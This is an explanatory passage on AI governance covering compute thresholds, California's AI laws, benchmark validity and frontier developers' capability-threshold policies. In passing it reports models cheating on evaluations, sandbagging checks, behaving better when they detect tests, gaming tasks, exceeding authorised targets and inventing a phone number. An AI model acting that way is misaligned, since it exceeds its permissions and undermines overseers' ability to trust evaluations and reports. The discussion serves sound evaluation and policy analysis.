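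This takes far less compute than training. A model with 70 billion parameters performs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so fifty answers of 10,000 tokens each take 7 × 10^16 operations. The training run in the last section took 6.3 × 10^24, about 90 million times as many. But repeated attempts help only if somebody can recognise a success. Testing an exploit on a computer is easy, but an amateur with 50 recipes for a pathogen may have no safe way to find out which one works.

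*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European AI Act, the revoked American executive order and the UK's voluntary code attach no duties to inference. Ansari suggests that an ability that would normally take 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 in a system that uses inference heavily. This figure is not a measurement, but if it is right, such a system would fall well below every general threshold for advanced models.

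Ansari's survey doesn't include the American state laws, but California's definition, in AGORA's copy of SB 53, also counts only the compute used to train a model and later change it. California's duties that apply once a model is in use, such as incident reporting, still depend on its training compute.

Barnett partly defends the existing approach. He argues that if dangerous abilities require a lot of inference, only large data centres will be able to supply it, and a government that monitors training could monitor those too. Scher doubts that cost will protect anyone, and cites a study in which each successful cyberattack cost about $24 in model use. The critic of Scher's estimates replied that cost still matters for the hardest tasks models can do today.

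A compute threshold for inference wouldn't work like one for training. The 50 attempts in the example use too little compute to stand out, while the total compute used by a popular model mostly depends on how many people use it. A regulator would need to know what people were asking for, which raises privacy problems. Ansari rated 20 ways to govern inference and found that companies already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. But these methods work mainly when the company running the model cooperates, and none would be adequate against a well-equipped state.

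### Distillation from a larger model

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". The student learns more from each example than it would from ordinary text, because the teacher provides probabilities for the possible next words as well as the word that came next. DistilBERT, an early student, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. If a developer could do the same with a teacher trained on 10^26 operations, the student would need about 3 × 10^24, less than a third of the European threshold.

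The same ratio may not hold for every model, since DistilBERT and its teacher were tiny by current standards. But distillation is now common. Meta, for example, used a larger model called Behemoth to help train its small and medium Llama 4 models. According to Epoch AI, policies usually count only the student's training run. European law does count the computing used to generate synthetic training text, which made up about a quarter of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4. Even then, most of the text's value comes from training the model that wrote it.

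Ho points out that distillation can't produce the first model with a new ability, because somebody has to train the teacher. The teacher's developer would normally be over the threshold already, and a regulator could ask what that company intends to distil. Asking the developer works less well if another company makes the student. Reading the teacher's exact probabilities takes special access, but anyone who can use a model can collect its answers and train on them. Regulators might not notice this either. Ansari's paper on hardware found that the EU, the UK and the United States under the executive order all relied on companies to report their own compute and had no independent way to check for distillation.

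### Tools added at deployment

A model that can only write text may suggest a program with a mistake in it. If the same model can run the program, read the error message and try again, it may fix the mistake. The software that makes this possible is called scaffolding. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, gives the Claude models access to a programmer's files and tools. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3 performed much better with tools than without them, though its training compute was the same.

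Tools can be added to a model long after its developer has counted its training compute, often by somebody else. Epoch AI, like Heim and Koessler, replies that compute thresholds only need to identify models worth examining, and evaluators can then test those models with tools attached. But if a model below the threshold becomes dangerous only once somebody connects it to the right software, the threshold doesn't require anyone to examine it.

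### Specialised models

Some harmful systems never needed much compute. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes small models that the Ukrainian military uses on modest hardware. These models have millions of parameters, about a thousandth as many as the smallest large language models. The paper also mentions a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied warships.

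These examples show that a small model can be an effective weapon, but they aren't strong evidence against the AI Act or the state laws, which weren't written to control battlefield equipment. Drug discovery provides a better example. Researchers easily repurposed an AI system designed to find medicines so that it proposed thousands of potentially lethal compounds, many of which weren't on government watchlists. Proposing a compound is much easier than making one, but the research concerned the kind of chemical danger that AI safety laws are supposed to address. Even the executive order's lower threshold for biological models wouldn't have covered a chemical model.

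### Which failures would a lower number repair?

Lowering the compute threshold is a reasonable response to algorithmic progress. Epoch AI says that if better pre-training were the only change, policymakers could keep up by updating their thresholds from time to time. A state that cut its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would gain about two years if the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell threefold a year, but only seven months if it fell 60-fold. Each cut also makes the rule cover more harmless models.

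For reasoning training and distillation, changing which compute counts toward the threshold, and how much, would help more than changing the threshold itself. Regulators could give reasoning training extra weight, or add some of the teacher's compute to the student's total. But nobody knows what the weight should be, and it would probably differ between models. If regulators added all of the teacher's compute, even a very weak student of a large model would be over the threshold. Epoch AI thinks researchers understand too little about how the different kinds of training combine to design a reliable formula.

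No training threshold fixes the other failures. When a user adds tools or pays for 50 attempts, the model's training compute stays the same, so a lower threshold helps only by covering more models from the start. It would have to be very low to cover small specialised models. By the rule for language models, training a model with 10 million parameters on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^17 operations, which one A100 chip running at full speed could finish in about half an hour. A threshold low enough to include that model would also cover student projects, and regulators would again need some other way to decide which models to examine.

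### Did compute narrow the problem?

Gupta and Reddie argue that American policy came to assume that the danger of an AI system depends mainly on how much compute went into it, an assumption they call the "LLM Mirage". Scaling laws made compute look decisive, and officials already knew how to control hardware. They could count chips and license exports, but a user's intentions and a system's effects are much harder to measure. Gupta and Reddie say that limiting compute gradually became the goal because the government never settled on what it meant by turning AI into a weapon.

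Gupta and Reddie's main evidence is the history of export controls. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that limited exports of advanced chips and of models trained with large amounts of compute. Within four months, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule, citing the burden on industry and harm to diplomatic relations. In December 2025, it allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that if the danger had been clearly defined, officials would have had to explain why these sales were safe.

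That is possible, but a new government with different priorities could have ignored a definition as easily as it dropped the rule. The argument about substitution is more convincing, though it fits some policies better than others. Export controls apply to chips before anyone knows how the buyer will use them, so they regulate the hardware itself. Executive Order 14110 also called for safety test results, and SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by its effects, so neither treated compute as the danger itself.

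The European Commission and California's legislature also both admitted that they knew about some of the omissions. By the standard set out at the start, this weakens the charge of premature taming, since they could name at least part of what they were leaving out, but it doesn't show that they had a plan for it.

Gupta and Reddie want governments to define the harmful uses they care about, test whether systems can perform them, and set compute thresholds based on the results. For chemical weapons, the test would be whether a system can design a new toxic molecule or a workable way to make one, rather than whether it can describe a nerve agent. They still consider compute relevant, and they admit that developers could game these tests too, or that the tests could reflect a government's narrow idea of security.

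### The veto of SB 1047

Governor Newsom had raised a similar objection when he vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. The bill would have required developers of very large models to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a system in risky settings, and that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

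So Newsom thought the bill covered both too little and too much, as a rule based on an imperfect proxy usually does. His worry about false security resembles Churchman's complaint that tamers remove only the growl. Like Churchman, he gave no evidence that people would be misled. If the problem was that SB 1047 missed small models, vetoing it left the large ones without its safeguards too. TheZvi, who supported the bill, argued in the newsletter essay *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the alternative was to let companies develop systems unsafely and then impose unenforceable limits on how people use them.

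After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who presented their conclusions in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The group thought training compute might be the "most attractive option" for deciding which models to cover, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). It also cautioned against thresholds based on features of the developer, such as its number of employees, though SB 53 later used revenue to decide which developers face its heavier duties.

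Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. It addresses the complaint about strict standards fairly well, because companies choose most of the standards they have to meet. It also puts more weight on what models can do and how people use them. A large developer's safety framework has to cover how the company reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and the company must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. The law also forbids companies that train frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which may help reduce false security.

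SB 53 does very little about small, specialised models. It applies only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so a model built solely to design toxic molecules would fall outside the law even if its training exceeded the threshold of 10^26 operations, and lowering the threshold would not bring it in.

The California Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year, and its first report to the Legislature is due by January 1, 2027. The department can only recommend changes, so a new threshold would need another law. Since the definition has to stay focused on the frontier, growing training runs are a reason to raise the threshold. A small model that had become dangerous wouldn't be at the frontier, and the department has no instruction to recommend covering it.

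## What does a benchmark score show about safety?

Gupta and Reddie wanted governments to test what AI systems can do, not just count the compute that went into them. The usual tool for this is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. But a benchmark score only describes how a model did on those tasks, which is usually not what people who quote it in an argument about safety want to know.

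Suppose a developer writes 200 requests for help with chemical weapons, and its new model refuses 196 of them, a score of 98%. To conclude that the model is unlikely to help anyone make a chemical weapon, we have to assume several things:

1. The 200 requests are similar to the ones that dangerous people would make.
2. The scoring rule can tell a refusal from an answer.
3. The developer tested the model with the settings and software that people will really use.
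4. The model behaves the same way outside the test.
5. Refusing these requests prevents harm.

Any of these can be false even though the model refused 196 requests. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where researchers can't measure intelligence directly the way they can measure height.

Governments have started to rely on benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review by Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, brings together about 100 studies of their flaws. It notes that benchmarks played a part in the revoked American executive order and the export rule of January 2025, and that people increasingly use them to give assurances about safety. One researcher it cites calls current practice a "minefield". The review is a good catalogue of what can go wrong,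 but it can't show how common the problems are, because it collected studies that had found problems.

### Do the tasks represent the ability?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new or heavily revised test of language models, selected from 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each paper defined its subject, chose its tasks and scored the answers. Nearly every paper had at least one weakness.

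About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, so only about two benchmarks in five had a definition that most researchers would accept. Tests of alignment often had this problem because people disagree about what "harmless" means. The developer in the example had to decide whether to include a question about how nerve agents affect the body, which either a doctor or a poisoner might ask. Rittel and Webber's choice of a performance measure is the same kind of decision.

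Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and at least a quarter relied partly on data that was easy to get. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its question writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles numbers that are harder to work with.

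Only 16% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a developer could easily announce a chance difference as progress. Suppose one model gets 80 out of 100 questions right and another gets 88 out of a different 100 of the same difficulty. If the models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

When two experts read the same paper for the review, their answers agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out tests that AI companies release without peer review, so it may not describe the tests companies use for their own safety claims.

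Even a well-chosen set of tasks can stop measuring what it was meant to measure once it gets into the training data, a problem called *contamination*. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, generally valid for what it covers. But models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, so part of the improvement in GSM8K scores probably came from memorization. Contamination can be unintentional, since a model's training text includes much of the internet. Even if no questions leak, developers will tend to keep the methods that raise their scores on a popular test, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

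A safety test is especially easy to spoil in this way. If the developer in the example publishes its 200 requests, anyone can train a model to refuse those 200, and the model's score will then show very little about whether it would refuse a different request.

The usual remedy is to keep some of the questions secret. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, revised its Intelligence Index, an average of many benchmarks, to give more weight to private tests. It also dropped the science test GPQA Diamond because it had become *saturated*, meaning that the best models now score so high that their scores hardly differ. New tests solve that problem but make it harder to compare results over time. The same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 61 on the index in early September and about 57 on the version the firm was using in November.

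### What happens when a model doesn't know?

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, came second in the Intelligence Index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It also came second for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. But Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that it had a "hallucination rate" of 59%. When it didn't answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time instead of declining to answer.

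A hallucination rate of 59% means that when the model didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time and declined to answer the rest. The rate is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. At a 59% rate, it gives wrong answers to 236 of the other 400 and declines 164. A second model that gets only 550 right but has a rate of 10% gives 45 wrong answers. The first model is more accurate but gives more than five times as many wrong answers, so which one is safer depends on whether anybody checks them.

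A benchmark that only counts correct answers encourages guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so if a wrong answer costs no more than a blank, a model should always guess. Taking off a third of a point for each wrong answer would remove the incentive, since the expected gain from a blind guess would be:

*¼ × 1 − ¾ × ⅓ = 0*

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from medicine. A model that always guesses will score higher on a multiple-choice medical exam than one that sometimes admits it doesn't know, but a doctor would be better off relying on the second model.

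Bean and colleagues found that 81% of benchmarks scored at least some answers by checking for an exact match with the expected one. This works for arithmetic, but a refusal can be worded in many ways. A program that looks for the words "I can't help with that" will also give full marks to a reply that begins with those words and then provides the harmful instructions. Developers can instead use a second AI model to mark the answers, which copes better with varied wording but can be fooled in other ways. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra at length, thought it was very good at producing answers that an AI marker would score highly, whether or not they were what the user wanted.

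### How can one model score both 70% and 100%?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it, and people can solve all the games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%. It also scored 70.3%.

The difference came from the software around the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an article by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, describes two setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using them. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the standard setup and 97.5% with an adapter.

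OpenAI had argued for this kind of change in July 2026. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, did so badly on puzzle games. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. OpenAI obviously wanted a better score, but its argument was reasonable, because a person who forgot most of their thinking after every move would also do badly.

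ARC Prize also has a good reason to use a standard setup, since it lets people compare models from different companies on the same terms. In that setup, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. So a headline writer could truthfully describe OpenAI's model as either the first to master the test or clearly worse than its main rival.

Settings affect scores even without an adapter. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored between 38.6% and 62.7% on the standard setup as ARC Prize raised its reasoning effort from medium to maximum. With an adapter it reached 99.9%, the figure OpenAI gave in its launch announcement.

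The right setup for a safety test depends on the question. A test of whether a model could help a criminal should use the best software a determined criminal could attach to it, because a lower score from weaker software would be falsely reassuring. A test of how often the model misleads ordinary customers should use the software those customers use. Readers can't answer either question from a score published without its setup.

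### Who decides which scores to publish?

A sound test can still mislead if developers take it many times and publish only their best result. Singh and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which looks at Chatbot Arena, a popular website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. A lead of 100 points means that people are expected to prefer the leading model about 64% of the time.

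Singh and colleagues found that the site let a small group of companies test several models privately and submit only the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing 10 variants raised the highest score by about 100 points.

As a simpler case, suppose a company enters ten identical copies of a model, and each copy's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 23 points too high. If the variants differ, some of the gain will be real, because the company has picked a better model. But Singh and colleagues also entered variants on the live site and found an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

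The site also showed commercial models to voters more often than openly available ones and removed fewer of them, so the developers of commercial models collected more data about what voters liked. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper about AI, concludes from this that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive a model's answers are to typical users. That is probably too strong, since people also prefer correct answers, but rewarding persuasiveness by accident is still worrying.

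Selective reporting can also happen outside leaderboards. A company trying to show that AI can do research could have a model write 50 papers, submit them all to conferences, and announce only the one that a conference accepts. Similarly, a developer could run ten safety tests and publish only the seven that went well. Readers can correct for this only if they know how many tests the developer ran.

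### Why checkable tasks are a biased sample

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool that the health software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Failures like this are the reason to worry about the fourth assumption in the list, that a model will behave the same way outside a test as it did inside.

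Benchmarks may also have a more systematic problem, because they mostly contain tasks with checkable answers, which a program can mark easily. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on these tasks and how well it does on open-ended ones. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out that any task precise enough to mark automatically is also precise enough to train on. A developer can let a model attempt it thousands of times and reward the successes. So models improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to measure.

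To see how this distorts an average, suppose a model starts out succeeding on 40% of both checkable and open-ended tasks. A year later, it succeeds on 90% of checkable tasks and 45% of open-ended ones. If 80% of a benchmark's tasks are checkable, the model's score rises from 40% to 81%. If only half of real work is checkable, its success rate on real work rises from 40% to 67.5%. That is still a big improvement, but the gain on the benchmark is about 50% larger.

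The main evidence for the gap comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave each of two AI agents the central question from an unpublished AI paper, along with six days, $3,000 of model use, and extra computing for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors firmly rejected the agents' papers, grading them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. When reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both spent less than half of their model budget.

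This is good evidence that there was a gap, since the agents couldn't look up the answers and the judges knew the questions well. But it covers only two papers, and the judges knew that an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. It also can't show that the gap is growing, because that would take at least two measurements at different times. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, and developers have released several stronger models since. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan plan to repeat the test regularly, which should show whether the gap is growing.

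Some dangerous abilities are easier to test automatically than others. A program can check whether an attacker has broken into a computer, so automatic tests may be a fairly good guide to hacking ability. Planning a months-long attempt to make a pathogen is much more open-ended, and a high score on biology questions could exaggerate how useful a model would be. Many behaviours people want from a safe model, such as noticing that an instruction no longer makes sense, are also hard for a program to mark.

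Benchmarks can also understate what an agent can do, which is worse if you are worried about danger. An agent might fail a task because it ran out of budget or got stuck on a test meant to keep out bots, though a person could have helped it past the obstacle in a minute. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend adding a few long, realistic trials in which people watch closely and may step in. In their first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store with only one avoidable piece of human help. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 was for development. The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. An ordinary coding test would have missed both the success and the invented number. However, such trials are slow, hard to repeat and nearly useless for ranking models.

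### When safety scores measure capability

Some benchmarks are meant to measure safety itself. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues asked whether these benchmarks measure anything that general tests of ability do not. For each of dozens of models, they combined results on tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed it. Scores on many of the benchmarks followed it closely, and many also rose with training compute.

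A company can therefore train a bigger model, get a higher "safety" score, and present ordinary progress as safety work, which is what the paper's title refers to. The AI laws of California and the European Union treat more training compute as a sign of more danger, yet on many of the benchmarks, models trained with more compute tended to score as safer.

A more capable model may make fewer mistakes when it gives medical advice and also be more useful to someone building a weapon. If a model has become more truthful because it knows more, the improvement is real and its users are better off. But the benchmark score doesn't show whether the company did anything for safety beyond making the model more capable, or whether the dangers that grow with capability have grown faster than the benefits.

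Ren and colleagues wanted safety research to focus on goals that can be separated from general ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two older ideas from psychology that make this more exact. Convergent validity requires tests of the same quality to agree with each other, and discriminant validity requires the pattern of scores to separate that quality from others. A truthfulness test that reproduces the ranking from a general knowledge test has a problem with discriminant validity. But discriminant validity doesn't guarantee convergent validity, so a low correlation with capability isn't enough to make something a good safety test.

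GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% for alignment on a benchmark called GDPx, four times the previous best of 9.3%, held by Claude Fable 5.2. The two models are close in general ability, so the score isn't just measuring that. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that reported the result, said much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where the model asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted this result in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* but still thought the model "seems pretty misaligned". He complained that it gamed its tasks and often went beyond what the user had asked for.

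His judgment rests on impressions and other people's reports, so it shouldn't simply overrule the benchmark. Both are probably right about different things, since a model can be careful with medical records and careless about the limits of a programming task. A single number for "alignment" would then hide the difference, and a hospital and a software company would need different numbers.

Even a good measure of how a model behaves doesn't show how much harm it will do. Suppose 10,000 people with bad intentions each send one request to a model that refuses 98% of such requests. About 200 get an answer. A second model refuses only 90%, so about 1,000 get an answer, but its answers about chemistry are so poor that none of them work. The second model has the worse safety score but is less dangerous. To judge how dangerous the first model is, you would need to know how many of the 200 people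 could use what they were told, and whether they could have found it in a library.

### What shared tests are good for

Benchmarks are still useful, because without them people would have to rely on what companies say about their own products, which is usually flattering. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, calling it the world's most intelligent model. In *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Artificial Analysis put it level with OpenAI's previous model on the Intelligence Index and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1, though it did much better on coding. People can dispute whether the index measures intelligence, but OpenAI's claim was too vague to check, or to argue about usefully, until somebody chose a test.

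Shared tests also reveal when models get worse. When OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Sol with GPT-6.2 Sol, the new model scored higher on the general index but 14 points lower on a test that asks questions about software. Artificial Analysis traced the drop to the new model leaving out key facts more often. A user who read only the overall score would have expected an improvement, and many individual complaints would have been needed to establish the decline. Realistic trials are poor at detecting such declines because a difference between two runs may be luck.

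A benchmark can also let a developer measure and fix a problem revealed by an accident. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will exceed its permissions. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

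This is a large improvement on a behaviour that clearly matters. OpenAI doesn't say it used the test to train the new model, though, so the test may have recorded the improvement without causing it. GPT-6 Astra may also have recognised the situation as a test and behaved better for that reason. And zero failures doesn't mean the true failure rate is zero. If OpenAI ran 100 trials, for example, a model that overstepped 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score, and 3% would be a lot for a model that carries out millions of tasks.

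## What happens when a test result decides which safeguards a model needs?

Somebody has to decide what to do about a benchmark score, and the largest AI developers have partly decided in advance. They have published frameworks that name certain dangerous abilities and describe the safeguards they plan to use once a model has them. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which the stronger safeguards should start. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which announced a new version of the company's framework, describes this approach as "conditional, or if-then, commitments".

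An if-then commitment consists of a danger, a test that stands in for that danger, a result, and a safeguard that depends on the result. A developer that misreads the test will use the wrong safeguards even if it fully keeps its commitment.

### A biological threshold, step by step

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

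Researchers have to test this indirectly, with exam questions about laboratory work or a trial on a harmless task. Someone at the company then has to judge whether the results amount to "significant" help, because the policy sets no numerical threshold for that word.

If the test results call for stronger safeguards, the model gets what Anthropic calls ASL-3 protections. Separate programs called classifiers block dangerous requests and answers, though trusted users can get exemptions. The company pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and it guards the model's weights against theft.

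The higher threshold is for new kinds of weapons. A model crosses it if the model could replace a specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit from the few hundred in the world. The policy suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for comparison. A fixed date is sensible, because a company that compared each model with the previous one might find only a small increase in danger every time and never conclude that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic rewrote the threshold's definition in May 2026 to match the threat more closely.

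Anthropic first used ASL-3 protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. It added them as a precaution because it could no longer show that the model was clearly under the threshold, as it had for earlier models. It hadn't established that Opus 4 was over the threshold.

### Ruling a danger out

Many tests of dangerous abilities work by elimination. Testers pick a task that is easier than causing the real harm, but that a dangerous model would be able to do. A model that can't answer textbook questions about growing bacteria, for example, is unlikely to guide a beginner through making a weapon. But if a model answers them all, the testers have learned very little, since plenty of harmless students can answer them too.

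Suppose the testers think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the easy test 95% of the time, and a harmless one would pass 40% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 2%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 37%. If models improve until harmless ones also pass 95% of the time, the chance stays at 20% whether the model passes or fails, so the test is useless.

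A model that passes every test of this kind has not been shown to be dangerous, but the developer can no longer use those tests as evidence that it is safe. The developer can add the safeguards anyway, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. It can also build harder tests or argue from other evidence that the model is still below the threshold. The last option is the most tempting for a company that wants to release a model, and it depends the most on judgement.

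A low score doesn't always rule out danger either. The testers may have written poor instructions or left out a tool that a criminal would use, or the model may not have done its best. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, faced this problem when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI system that reviewed GPT-5's reasoning helped to establish that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, and caught it cheating many times. The independent test also depended partly on what OpenAI said about its own model, because METR asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist" and the answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

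A good score on a test of how a model tends to behave may also exaggerate how well it will behave in ordinary use. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that AI systems typically detect when someone is testing them and behave better as a result.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is designed to work across a wide range of abilities. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a large set of tasks, many of them in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. A simple version of the underlying model is:

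*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)*

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. So a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean you can leave the model alone for 12 hours and expect the work to be right.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

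Their report's full title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, and they became too easy for the models. METR added longer ones, but by February 2026 the best models had nearly saturated those too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. There were few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long they would take a person. The results also depended more on how METR analysed them. That spring, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less.

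Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Timing two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of specialist work, and there may be several new models to test by the time the experts finish.

If a company had promised extra safeguards for any model that reached a horizon of 24 hours, nobody could have said whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached it. The best estimate is half that limit and the top of the interval is nearly three times it, so the company and a critic could cite the same result for opposite conclusions.

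The rate of growth is easier to establish than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, recalculated METR's figures in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human completion times, if it were as large as the variation in how fast people work, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

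Even a steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This again raises the question of construct validity, because human working time is only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model.

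The time horizon is also measured mostly on tasks with checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They were improving on tasks that are hard to score, but a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do any 27-hour job.

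### From fixed tests to judgement

Anthropic's framework has changed a great deal since 2023, and its changelog gives the company's reasons:

- In October 2024, it stopped using tests specified in advance and required staff to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also dropped a sixfold safety margin, because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to say how large a margin should be.
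- In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. It said that dangerous abilities don't arrive in tidy groups.
- In May 2025, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to defend against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees who could steal a model didn't add much to the risks in question.
- In February 2026, it rewrote the whole policy. It now describes the argument a developer should make about future models instead of listing the controls they will need, because it found such lists "overly rigid".

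The 2026 version also changed Anthropic's original commitment to pause development and deployment if the safeguards aren't ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The current policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic won't promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own if others don't. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or if all its competitors at the frontier have strong safeguards and its own are worse.

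In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. He described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle.

Anthropic's technical reasons are mostly good. A test that every model passes shouldn't decide anything, and a company that keeps it because of an old promise isn't being careful. The argument about competitors may be correct, but it concerns what a company will do about a danger rather than how well anyone can measure it, so it would apply even if the tests were perfect. Both changes also make the policy harder to check. An outsider could find out whether Anthropic had kept a sixfold margin, but whether it has made "a strong argument" depends on the reader's judgment. Anthropic admits that people may disagree widely about what good risk assessment looks like.

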